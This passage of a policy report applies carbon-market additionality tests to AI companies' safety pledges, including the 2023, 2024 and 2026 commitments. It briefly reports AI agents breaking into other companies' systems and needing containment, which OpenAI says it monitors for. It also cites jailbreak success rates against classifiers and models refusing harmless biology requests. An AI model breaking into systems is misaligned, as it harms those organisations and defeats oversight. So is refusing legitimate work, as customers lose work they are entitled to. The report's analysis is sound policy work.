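| 1/3 | $1.67 | 50 | 0 | 167,000 | 0 | 167,000 |

When the regulator halves the credits, the $4 projects drop out. Only a third of the remaining projects are additional, so one credit for every two tonnes is still too many. If the regulator then issues one credit for every three tonnes, the $2 projects drop out too and only free riders remain. At a price of $5, no discount makes the credits match the savings in this example.

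The objection is weaker than it first looks. Halving the credits drove out half of the additional projects, but it also cut the excess from 500,000 tonnes to 125,000. If the only aim is to stop offsets from raising total emissions, the discounted scheme is better than the original. However, it loses 250,000 tonnes of real savings that the original scheme would have produced.

The result also depends on the price of credits. If the discount made credits scarce and the price rose to $8, developers would again earn $4 for each claimed tonne and every additional project could stay. The scheme would then issue 500,000 credits for 500,000 tonnes, as intended. But buyers will not pay $8 if they can buy undiscounted credits elsewhere for $5.

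Discounts therefore do least damage where cutting emissions costs little compared with the credit price. Refrigerant factories could destroy HFC-23 so cheaply that even a 90% discount would have left them a profit when credit prices peaked. Wind farms can have much less room for a discount. One of the invented $100 million farms earned a return of 9.5% without credits and 10.2% with them, just above its 10% benchmark. Halving its credit income would lower its return with credits to about 9.9%, so the developer would not build it. A neighbouring farm with a return of 11% would still go ahead and collect its half credits.

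### What the Article 6.4 mechanism tests first

Projects under the Article 6.4 mechanism must first pass its additionality tests. The rules then lower the baseline used to calculate their credits, but they do not discount the credits for the chance that a project is non-additional.

Version 2.0 of the UNFCCC's additionality standard took effect on 21 May 2026, and a draft of version 3 followed in July. Under version 2.0, every methodology must include the legal test and an analysis of lock-in risk. Lock-in means committing a country to high emissions for years, for example by building a coal plant that will run for decades. A project must not prolong the use of technologies incompatible with the Paris Agreement's long-term goals, and any long-lived equipment it uses must be among the lowest-emitting options in the region.

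The lock-in test adds a requirement to the usual definition of "additional". An efficient coal plant that a company would build only because of credits is additional in the usual sense, but it could still fail the lock-in test. Methodologies for equipment that lasts no more than ten years may assume no lock-in risk, but they then expire at the end of 2030 unless the mechanism renews them.

Investment analysis is the default way to show that a project needs credits. Anyone who proposes a methodology without it must explain why and still provide information about the projects' finances. Barrier analysis is mainly for activities in individual households, such as distributing stoves, and for small organisations that cannot usually borrow or raise money from outsiders. A methodology that uses either analysis must also include a common-practice test.

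Several details address weaknesses in the CDM's investment test:

- The developer's figures must be consistent with what it told its managers, investors and lenders when the project started. Some CDM developers gave their lenders a different analysis.
- If other companies could also build the project, the benchmark is the stricter of the developer's own required return and the usual return for that kind of investment. A company that accepts 9% can no longer use a market benchmark of 10% to show that a wind farm earning 9.1% needs help.
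- The developer must leave out the cost of applying for credits, which would make the project look less profitable.
- If public grants are worth more than the expected credit income, the developer must show that the government would not have covered the rest of the cost as well.

Under the standard's general requirements, credits must also enable the project to go ahead. This would be hard to show for the invented farm whose return rose only from 9.1% to 9.8%. But the detailed rules for investment analysis test only whether a project would be viable without credits, so it isn't clear how strictly certifiers will apply the general requirement.

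A methodology can replace the investment, barrier and common-practice tests with a performance threshold, such as a maximum level of emissions per tonne of cement. The threshold must be strict enough that a project passing it is at least 90% likely to be additional. If the likelihood were exactly 90%, about one in ten passing projects would be a free rider, and a regulator could discount for this by issuing nine credits for every ten tonnes. The standard does not do this, but it permits the threshold only where the baseline is already based on the best available technology or on unusually clean competitors.

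### Lowering the baseline

The UNFCCC's baseline standard, in force since May 2025, lets methodologies start from one of three figures: the emissions of the best technology that is available and economically feasible, the average emissions of the cleanest 20% or fewer of comparable activities, or a project's existing or past emissions. The third option is meant for cases where data on similar activities are scarce. Because it usually gives the highest baseline, it is adjusted downward from the first year, while the other two are not adjusted until the second.

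For a baseline taken from existing or past emissions, the standard method is to calculate two figures and use the lower one:

BE × (1 − U)

BE − 0.1 × (BE − AE)

BE is the unadjusted baseline and AE is what the developer expects to emit with the project. U is the uncertainty in the baseline, measured as the distance from the central estimate down to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, divided by the central estimate. If the central estimate is 100,000 tonnes and the lower end is 92,000, U is 8%.

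The first formula gives the developer the lowest baseline that the data reasonably support. The second guarantees a minimum deduction even if the developer claims to know the baseline precisely. This minimum is 10% of the expected saving. A press summary has wrongly described it as 10% of business-as-usual emissions. For a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and expected emissions of 40,000, the minimum deduction is 6,000 tonnes, whereas the press summary's version would give 10,000.

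The table applies both formulas to invented projects with a baseline of 100,000 tonnes. Each project is assumed to emit what its developer expected, with no other deductions.

| Expected emissions | U | BE × (1 − U) | BE − 0.1 × (BE − AE) | Adjusted baseline | First-year credits | Share of claimed saving credited |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 | 8% | 92,000 | 94,000 | 92,000 | 52,000 | 87% |
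| 40,000 | 5% | 95,000 | 94,000 | 94,000 | 54,000 | 90% |
| 90,000 | 5% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 8% | 92,000 | 99,000 | 92,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The adjustment barely affects a project that more than halves its emissions. But a factory that cuts its emissions by 10% loses at least half of its credits in these examples, and with an uncertainty of 10% it would earn nothing. This is harsh if the factory's saving is real, but defensible, because an error of a few percent in the baseline could account for the whole claimed saving. The formula addresses the signal-and-noise problem that Cames and colleagues identified in the investment test, but for tonnes instead of returns.

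The deduction must then grow by at least 1% of first-year baseline emissions per year, with increases made either annually or in steps no more than three years apart. For the project in the first row, that is at least 1,000 tonnes a year. If nothing else changes, its credits fall from 52,000 in the first year to 43,000 in the tenth. Over the ten years it earns 475,000 credits, or 79% of its claimed saving of 600,000 tonnes. The factory in the third row earns 5,000 credits in the first year and none from the sixth year on.

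The yearly increase also applies to baselines based on the best technology or the cleanest competitors, but the mechanism can exempt them, for example if the increase would leave a project with no credits. The standard lets methodologies use smaller increases for early-stage technologies that are far from profitable, and larger ones for technologies that are nearly profitable. This partly answers the objection to uniform discounts, since the projects with the highest costs can lose the fewest credits. The 1% minimum still applies to both groups, so the difference comes from cutting credits further for the nearly profitable technologies.

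### The comparison with business as usual

Before the adjusted baseline of 92,000 tonnes is final, the developer must estimate business as usual, which could be the continuation of past emissions or a switch to another technology that makes economic sense. If several scenarios are plausible, the developer must choose the most conservative. The standard method then lowers that estimate using the same two formulas, with the business-as-usual figure in place of the baseline.

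Suppose the most likely business-as-usual level is 90,000 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 5%. The first formula gives 85,500 tonnes and the second gives 85,000, so the conservative figure is 85,000. When the project later reports its emissions, the mechanism uses the lower of the two results for each year. The baseline drops from 92,000 tonnes to 85,000, so the project earns 45,000 credits instead of 52,000.

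Identifying business as usual correctly can matter much more than lowering the baseline by a few percent. The first hypothetical power plant in this report was the cheapest source of electricity, and its owner would have built it without credits. Lowering its old baseline of 100,000 tonnes by 8% would still leave it with 52,000 empty credits. But if the developer recognises that the new plant is the technology that makes economic sense, business as usual is 40,000 tonnes and the plant earns no credits.

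That result depends on someone recognising that the plant is profitable. A developer that has already persuaded a certifier that its plant would lose money without credits can also argue that business as usual is the old coal plant. The downward adjustment allows for error in a measured quantity, but it cannot correct a wrong judgement about whether the project would have happened without credits. If it would have, none of the remaining credits represents a real cut in emissions.

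### The easier path for old CDM projects

Governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021 that a project already registered under the CDM could apply to move to the new mechanism if its host government approved. The project could then keep its CDM methodology, and so avoid the new baseline formulas, until its current crediting period ended or until the end of 2025, whichever came first.

The practical case for this path is that investors relied on the old rules when they paid for these projects. A developer that needed the credits might stop running its landfill flare if the income disappeared. But the path carried over the CDM's approvals, including those for wind farms and dams that probably never needed credits, and changing schemes does not make such projects additional.

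Jain (2026), in *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline as backlog and methodology rollout weigh*, reported in July that the need for host governments' approval had reduced the number of projects on their way into the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism (PACM). A backlog and the rollout of new methodologies were also holding back supply. Governments have a reason to be selective, because if they let another country use the credits, they can no longer count those savings towards their own climate targets. That reason has little to do with additionality, so we should not assume that the projects they approved were the ones that needed the money.

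### The dispute at COP31

In November 2026, at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, some governments raised the concern that the mechanism had become too cautious. According to UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News, the first draft of a decision called for the Supervisory Body, the UN panel in charge of the mechanism, to assess how its conservative assumptions together affect the number of credits, costs and prices. The aim was to prevent an "excessive accumulation of conservative adjustments".

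The concerns came from the Like-Minded Group of Developing Countries, which includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, and from the least developed and landlocked countries. Singapore and some Latin American countries stressed that projects must remain financially viable, while South Korea wanted proportionate requirements. The EU, Switzerland and Senegal opposed lowering the standards or assessing how profitable projects would be. Erika Lennon of the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, called looser rules a "license to pollute".

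The complaint about accumulation has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a saving depends on two measurements with independent errors, each of which could make it 8% too high. A methodology that deducts 8% for each in turn removes 15.4% of the credits. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard formula gives a combined uncertainty of about 11.3% (the square root of 8² + 8²). Deducting for each error separately therefore credits less than the evidence justifies, and the gap widens with each additional source of error.

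The existing rules allow a remedy. The baseline standard lets methodologies calculate overall uncertainty with formulas that combine errors instead of treating each one separately. Its two formulas for the downward adjustment are alternatives, so a project takes only the larger deduction. A review could check whether methodologies deduct twice for the same uncertainty elsewhere.

But these calculations assume that errors are as likely to be too low as too high, and evidence from carbon markets suggests that they are more often too high. Evaluations of forest and cookstove projects found around ten times as many credits as the savings justified, largely because of assumptions developers chose. Removing 15% from a claim that is ten times too large makes little difference. Deductions for random error therefore do little to protect against biased claims, even when the deductions seem excessive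 to an honest developer.

The dispute was mainly about cookstoves. In October 2026 the Supervisory Body approved two methodologies for them, one for stoves that burn less wood or charcoal and one for stoves that use electricity or bottled gas. UA.News' *UN introduces carbon credit reserve for clean cookstove projects* reports that projects with more efficient stoves must put part of their credits into a reserve in case the trees they save later burn or are cut down. The starting rate for risks caused by people is 20%, and a country with forest protection plans and a long-term climate strategy can lower it by up to two thirds. Risks such as fire and drought raise the rate. Even in the safest places, a project must set aside at least 9% of the credits it earns for preserved wood.

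For a developer, a reserve is much like a discount, since a project that earns 10,000 credits for preserved wood can sell at most 9,100 of them. But the reserve insures against losing a real saving later, while a discount is applied on the assumption that part of the saving was never real. UA.News reports that developers, corporate buyers, some environmental organisations and the UN Environment Programme asked for an exemption from the reserve, but the Supervisory Body refused.

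Deductions that make projects unprofitable drive out the same projects as a uniform discount. Developing countries therefore have reason to worry about the quality of the remaining projects as well as their number. But removing the deductions would also reward free riders. In the earlier table, returning from half credits to full credits adds 250,000 tonnes of real savings and 625,000 credits, so the excess of credits over real savings grows by 375,000. A narrower concession, for types of project with strong evidence that they need the income, would do less harm.

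*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed overall pact in the final hours. Countries still adopted separate decisions, including some on Article 6 carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The request for a review of conservative adjustments comes from the first draft, which negotiators could still change, so it should not be read as an instruction from governments to the Supervisory Body.

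## Were AI companies' pledges already planned or required?

To apply the carbon market's timing and legal tests to an AI company's pledge, an assessor can check whether the company already followed the promised practice and whether a law already required it or soon would. The verdicts in this section are inferences from dates and published texts.

Companies seldom publish their internal plans, so their published practices have to serve as a proxy for what they planned. This proxy is imperfect because a company may plan a measure without announcing it, or announce one and later drop it.

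### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

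The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. In the first, companies promised to red-team every major release, both themselves and with outside experts. Red-teaming means testing a model by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. They would test whether a model could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether it could copy itself or control physical systems, and whether it was biased. Companies also promised to guard unreleased models against theft, label AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on each new model's abilities and limits.

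Some signatories were red-teaming their models before the July 2023 pledge. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published that March, describes how more than 50 outside experts attacked the model before its release. They covered weapons, cybersecurity and bias, and an outside group tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. The pledge lists similar risks. Researchers at Anthropic published a collection of nearly 39,000 attacks on language models in August 2022. Meta released its Llama 2 model three days before the pledge was announced, with a paper describing red-teaming by more than 350 people.

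The date of signing may be too late a cut-off, because companies can act in anticipation of a pledge they are still negotiating. The White House invited the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting in May 2023, but the OpenAI and Anthropic tests came before that meeting too. Meta was not one of the four companies, and red-teaming with hundreds of people takes time to arrange, so its tests were probably also already planned.

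OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models before they made the pledge in July 2023, though the pledge could still have kept them doing so. The commitments apply only to models more powerful than a company's best model at the time, and nothing a company published before July 2023 can show how it would have tested its next model without the pledge. The records of OpenAI and Anthropic also provide little evidence about the other signatories, each of which would need its own dated history.

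The promise of red-teaming passes the legal test easily, because no American law required it in 2023. The companies intended their commitments to last only until regulation on the same subjects took effect. A presidential order that October required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government, but it did not require them to do the red-teaming.

Google was probably working on labelling AI-generated content before it signed the July pledges, although labelling looks newer than red-teaming. It launched SynthID, a tool that puts an invisible watermark in images, five weeks after the announcement, and it is unlikely to have built the tool in that time. Some of the other promises are too vague to judge. For example, companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information, and no record of earlier practice could show whether they did more of that than they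 had planned.

Giving government testers access was a clearer departure from existing practice. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four large developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not provided this access by late April 2024. The delay suggests that the pledge required something these companies were not already doing, but also that it changed very little in its first six months.

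### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below it. If nothing could keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or release the model.

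The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul text also affirmed good practices, including red-teaming and protection against theft. Nine of them had already promised much the same to the White House, so for them this part of the text added almost nothing. Gold Standard's procedure for crediting government policies would exclude this part at the first step because it repeats an existing rule.

The frameworks themselves are easier to date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. The table adds the month each framework appeared.

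| Company | First framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Eight months before the Seoul pledge |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Five months before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Four days before |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Between the pledge and the deadline |
| Magic | July 2024 | Not one of the original sixteen |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) | February 2025 | Around the deadline |
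| Nvidia | Between March and December 2025 | Not one of the original sixteen |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | No framework for severe risks in general |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None listed | Missed the deadline |

The last two rows come from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia has a range of dates because in March 2025 METR still listed it among the companies without a framework.

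Ten of the original sixteen signatories published a framework and so kept their promise. But three of them had published before they signed, so the pledge can have produced at most seven new frameworks.

The late adopters are better evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect, because they published their frameworks after it. The pledge could have led Microsoft to publish its framework nine months later, but Anthropic had already written one eight months before the pledge. Six companies published in the month of the Paris summit, which would be a strange coincidence if the deadline had played no part.

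Google DeepMind's case is harder to classify. It published its framework four days before the summit, so under a strict timing test the framework counts as earlier practice. But the company knew the summit was coming and may have published because of it, and the gap is too short to support a conclusion either way.

Even for the late adopters, the Seoul deadline may have affected only when they published their frameworks. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and a year later it began requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice explaining how to do this was already in draft when the Paris summit met. Suppose a company would have published its framework in August 2025 to prepare for the Act, but published it in February because of the Seoul deadline. The pledge should then get credit for making publication six months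 earlier, but not for the framework itself. California's law on AI safety frameworks is less likely to explain the February rush, since the legislature passed it only in September 2025.

Some companies may also have adopted frameworks because their competitors had. By the middle of 2024 the three best-known developers all had one, and a company without one might have looked careless to customers and officials. Magic, a small developer of coding models, published a framework in July 2024 although it had not signed the pledge in Seoul. This is only one case, but it shows that a developer could adopt a framework without making the pledge.

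Mistral signed the pledge in Seoul, is based in France and falls under the AI Act, but METR lists no safety framework from it, so neither the pledge nor European law was enough to ensure that a company published one. A better test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. However, few large developers stayed out, and even fewer remained after the UK government added more names to the official list in February 2025.

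The frameworks also differ in how much they commit a company to. METR records whether each one includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. The Seoul text calls for all three. Of the seven companies that signed first and published later, five set thresholds, six have conditions for halting release and three have conditions for halting development. Among these seven, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all three elements, and Cohere has none. METR studied three existing policies in August 2024 and found that they already contained all three elements.

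The most complete frameworks came disproportionately from companies that did not need the pledge, which resembles adverse selection in carbon markets. If we credit the pledge with everything that followed it, it produced three full frameworks and four partial ones.

On the dates alone, the promise to publish fails the additionality test for Anthropic and OpenAI but passes it for the seven late signatories, none of which was legally required to publish a framework in February 2025. Public documents cannot show how many of the seven would have published anyway. Any effect the pledge had shrinks once the law requires the same thing, as happened with the hypothetical landfill's credits.

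### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to:

- monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and stop them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways;
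- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the whole arrangement.

Much of the first layer predated the accord. All six companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and according to METR's summary, all six cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The clause on unintended break-ins is newer. Only Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks list misaligned models or loss of control as a separate risk category. But the accord followed a series of breaches by AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. Companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems had an obvious reason to tighten their controls even without a pledge.

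The second layer is also hard to distinguish from existing practice. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already had internal safety teams. OpenAI, a signatory, had gone further in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, telling American lawmakers that many building blocks of a safety framework already existed, including the earlier White House commitments and developers' work with the government's AI testing centre. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the blueprint to 2 June, almost four months before the accord. OpenAI was arguing for a particular kind of federal law, so it had a reason to stress how much was already in place. Still, the blueprint is dated evidence from a signatory, which most pledges lack.

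The pledge to use an outside auditor is more plausibly new. Developers already used outside testers, and a presidential order in June had asked them to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But testers usually examine what a model can do, while an auditor under the accord would examine whether the company's own controls work, which is more intrusive.

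The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies may choose their own auditors, which Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes as a way to avoid government licensing. Letting companies choose also creates the same conflict of interest as in carbon certification.

The board committee fails the timing test for at least one company. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with the power to delay a release.

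### What the law already required in 2026

Two sets of legal duties were already in force when the companies signed. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. As quoted by METR, it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most advanced models. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and makes sure staff follow the framework, but it does not have to hire an auditor.

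The EU AI Act's duties have applied since August 2025. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk, to have outside evaluators test their models (with some exceptions), and to assign clear responsibility for oversight. A board committee would meet that last requirement. Meta declined to sign the code, so a board committee there would go further beyond its European obligations than one at OpenAI or Anthropic.

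Other legal duties start later. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring also lists safety audits in Illinois and California laws, signed around the time of the accord, that set up a process for validating AI auditors. The Illinois audits are the closest legal match to the accord's third layer. Once a company must undergo them, the accord adds only what the statute doesn't require, such as starting audits earlier.

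Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluation and stronger internal risk management. The Article 6.4 rules for carbon projects would leave the bill out of the baseline until lawmakers adopted it. But if Congress would have passed the bill and drops it because of the accord, the counterfactual includes that law, and companies could end up doing less than they would have done without the accord.

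| Part of the accord | Earlier practice | Legal duty in force at signing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Frameworks at all six companies | Largely, in California and the EU | Mostly fails |
| Preventing unintended break-ins | A separate risk category in two of six frameworks | Partly | Cannot be judged, because the 2026 breaches are a rival cause |
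| Internal checking team | Common | Partly | Mostly fails |
| Independent auditor of controls | Outside testing of models, but less often of controls | Outside testing under the EU code, with exceptions | Survives in part, until state audit duties begin |
| Independent board committee | OpenAI since 2024 | One option under the EU code | Fails for OpenAI, unclear for the rest |

The answer may differ by company. California's legal duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, but the law covers it if the models it trains are large enough. If the law does not cover Nvidia, its pledge goes further beyond its legal duties than the same pledge from Google.

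The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the meeting took place on 3 December 2026, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

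Like the notices that replaced board minutes in the CDM, the White House statement is a dated public record, but it records only intentions. A company that renames an existing safety team in December will meet the deadline without changing anything, and so will OpenAI if the committee that meets in January is the one it has had since 2024. A company's first contract with an auditor to inspect its controls would be much better evidence of a change, unless the company was already negotiating it before September.

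## Would the AI safety measures have been adopted for commercial reasons?

A company can have commercial reasons to adopt a safety measure even when the measure is new and not legally required. The investment test in carbon markets checks whether a project would have been worth building without credits. A similar test for AI would check whether a measure would have been worth adopting without the pledge.

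A safety measure can require computing and staff, delay releases, and make the model refuse harmless requests, which may drive customers away. The company can also benefit from a more usable product, business customers who would otherwise stay away, lower liability, and protection for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If the benefits to the company exceed the costs, it had a commercial reason to adopt the measure anyway.

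The carbon test leaves out income from credits. The AI version must likewise leave out whatever a company gains by pledging, such as goodwill from officials or a better chance of avoiding regulation. Sales to a bank that prefers a safer model count as a commercial return, but the benefit of a senator dropping a bill because of the pledge does not. A reputation for safety may impress both the bank and the senator, and even the company would find it hard to separate the two effects.

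### Training models to follow instructions and refuse harm

Companies have a clear commercial reason to train models to follow instructions. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people hired to compare answers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For a full-size model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI did this more than a year before the White House commitments, so it didn't need a pledge to adopt the method.

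It is less clear whether developers would train models to refuse harmful requests for commercial reasons alone. Few businesses want a chatbot that abuses their customers, but they also lose out when a model refuses legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Anthropic models refused biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. A biotechnology company would struggle to rely on a model that refused more than a third of its harmless sequences. A developer that wants such customers therefore has a commercial reason to make its models refuse less, and is more likely to need another motive for strict refusals in biology.

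### Misuse filters

A misuse filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Some businesses want filters for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes free models that check text against a policy the user writes, and suggests that a gaming forum or a review site might use them. The chat platform Discord took part in early testing.

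A filter against biological or chemical weapons has a weaker commercial case because most of the people it protects are not customers. But such filters have become much cheaper to run. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, acknowledges that these drawbacks limited the system's use. The newer version screens every exchange with a low-compute check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. It adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

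Broader checks require more computing. OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. This monitoring looks for misconduct by the models, not their users. The company has since extended it to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

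Filters can also slow a model's replies, though suppliers are working on this. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a chip their company has planned but not yet made could return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than the Nvidia processor they tested.

The benefit to customers is much harder to find in published sources than the computing cost, and it can decide the result. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of access to its model each year and spends $500 million on computing to serve its customers. A filter would add 5% to the computing bill. The table compares two assumptions about how much of its sales the developer would lose without the filter. All the figures are invented.

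| Yearly effect of the filter ($ million) | 5% of sales depend on it | 8% of sales depend on it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing | −25 | −25 |
| Staff | −8 | −8 |
| Later releases | −5 | −5 |
| Harmless requests refused | −2 | −2 |
| Lower expected liability | +6 | +6 |
| Profit from customers who would otherwise leave | +25 | +40 |
| Net return | −9 | +6 |

The filter loses money at 5%, so the pledge looks necessary, but at 8% the filter would be worth adopting for commercial reasons alone. The break-even point is 6.8%, and an outsider could not tell which side of it the developer was on. A developer that wanted credit for restraint would have an incentive to choose the lower estimate.

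Whether the filter makes commercial sense also depends on its computing cost. It would lose money under both assumptions if it added 23.7% to the computing bill, as Anthropic's first version did, but would be profitable under both if it added 1%. A developer that adopted the filter before the cost fell therefore has a better claim to restraint than one that adopted it afterward.

A developer might have adopted a filter that loses money even without the pledge. The developer's managers may believe that preventing weapons attacks is worth the expense, just as a government may build an unprofitable dam for energy security.

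### Security for model weights

A rival that stole a developer's model weights could run the same model without paying to train it, so the developer has an obvious reason to guard them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commitments' clause on insider threats, which calls for protections consistent with those for companies' "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This comes close to asking companies to do what they already planned to do.

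Commercial reasons don't justify every security measure, however. Suppose basic security costs $20 million a year and saves the company an expected $50 million in losses from theft. Defending against a foreign intelligence service would cost another $60 million but save the company only $15 million more, because most of the harm from such a theft would fall on the public. Only the stronger defence could be additional, because the basic security pays for itself. Similarly, when a landfill flares more gas than the law requires, only the extra flaring could be additional.

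A company's commercial motive for a safety measure also depends on its business. Secrecy has no commercial value for the weights of Meta's Llama models, because Meta has published them and anyone can download them.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that work served to contain OpenAI's own models after they had broken into another company's systems, so it is hard to say how much of the cost came from preventing theft.

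### Outside testing before release

Developers benefit from finding faults before their customers do, but their own staff can do much of the testing. Outside testers may have skills the company lacks, and buyers may trust their findings more. But outside testers also need access to confidential systems, may report bad news, and take time. If a new model would earn $5 million a week in extra profit, delaying its release for a six-week test would cost the developer $30 million, plus any testing fees.

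*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment in January 2026 as "voluntary participation by few developers". Most assessments examined what a model could do, and few covered the company's security or governance. The paper lists a small number of specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, along with government agencies in the United States and the UK. A shortage of testers could partly explain the low uptake. Still, companies seem less likely to adopt outside testing for severe dangers without a pledge than they are to adopt instruction training or basic security, because the testing delays them and much of its benefit goes to the public.

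### How many companies had adopted the measures

Outsiders cannot see a company's expected returns, but they can apply the common-practice test by counting how many companies have adopted a measure.

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

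The table shows how many companies scored a point for outside red-teaming and for cybersecurity practices that protect model weights. It separates members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, from the other signatories.

| Comparison group | Companies | Outside red-teaming | Cybersecurity for weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All signatories | 16 | 8 (50%) | 5 (31%) |
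| Forum members | 6 | 4 (67%) | 4 (67%) |
| Other signatories | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) |

The CDM treats a measure as common practice if more than a fifth of the comparison group, and at least four members, have adopted it. Both measures meet that test among the 16 signatories. Weight security is not common among companies outside the Forum, so an assessor could reverse the verdict on it by narrowing the group to them. An assessor could also reasonably argue against counting all 16, since some signatories largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

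Palantir is the only company outside the Forum with a point for weight security, and even that point is uncertain. The paper's table of indicators gives Palantir full marks for this promise, but its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero. This discrepancy accounts for the paper's two different averages for weight security, 17% and 23%. Without Palantir, four of the 16 companies protect their weights, barely enough to count as common practice.

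Whether a measure counts as common practice depends as much on how it is defined as on which companies are counted. Half of the 16 signatories used outside red-teamers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) covered all the risks named in the promise, so red-teaming of that breadth is not common practice.

A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so the counts may be too low. Adobe, for example, red-teams its image generator but received no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the testing covered. Companies also have good reason to keep some of their security practices secret.

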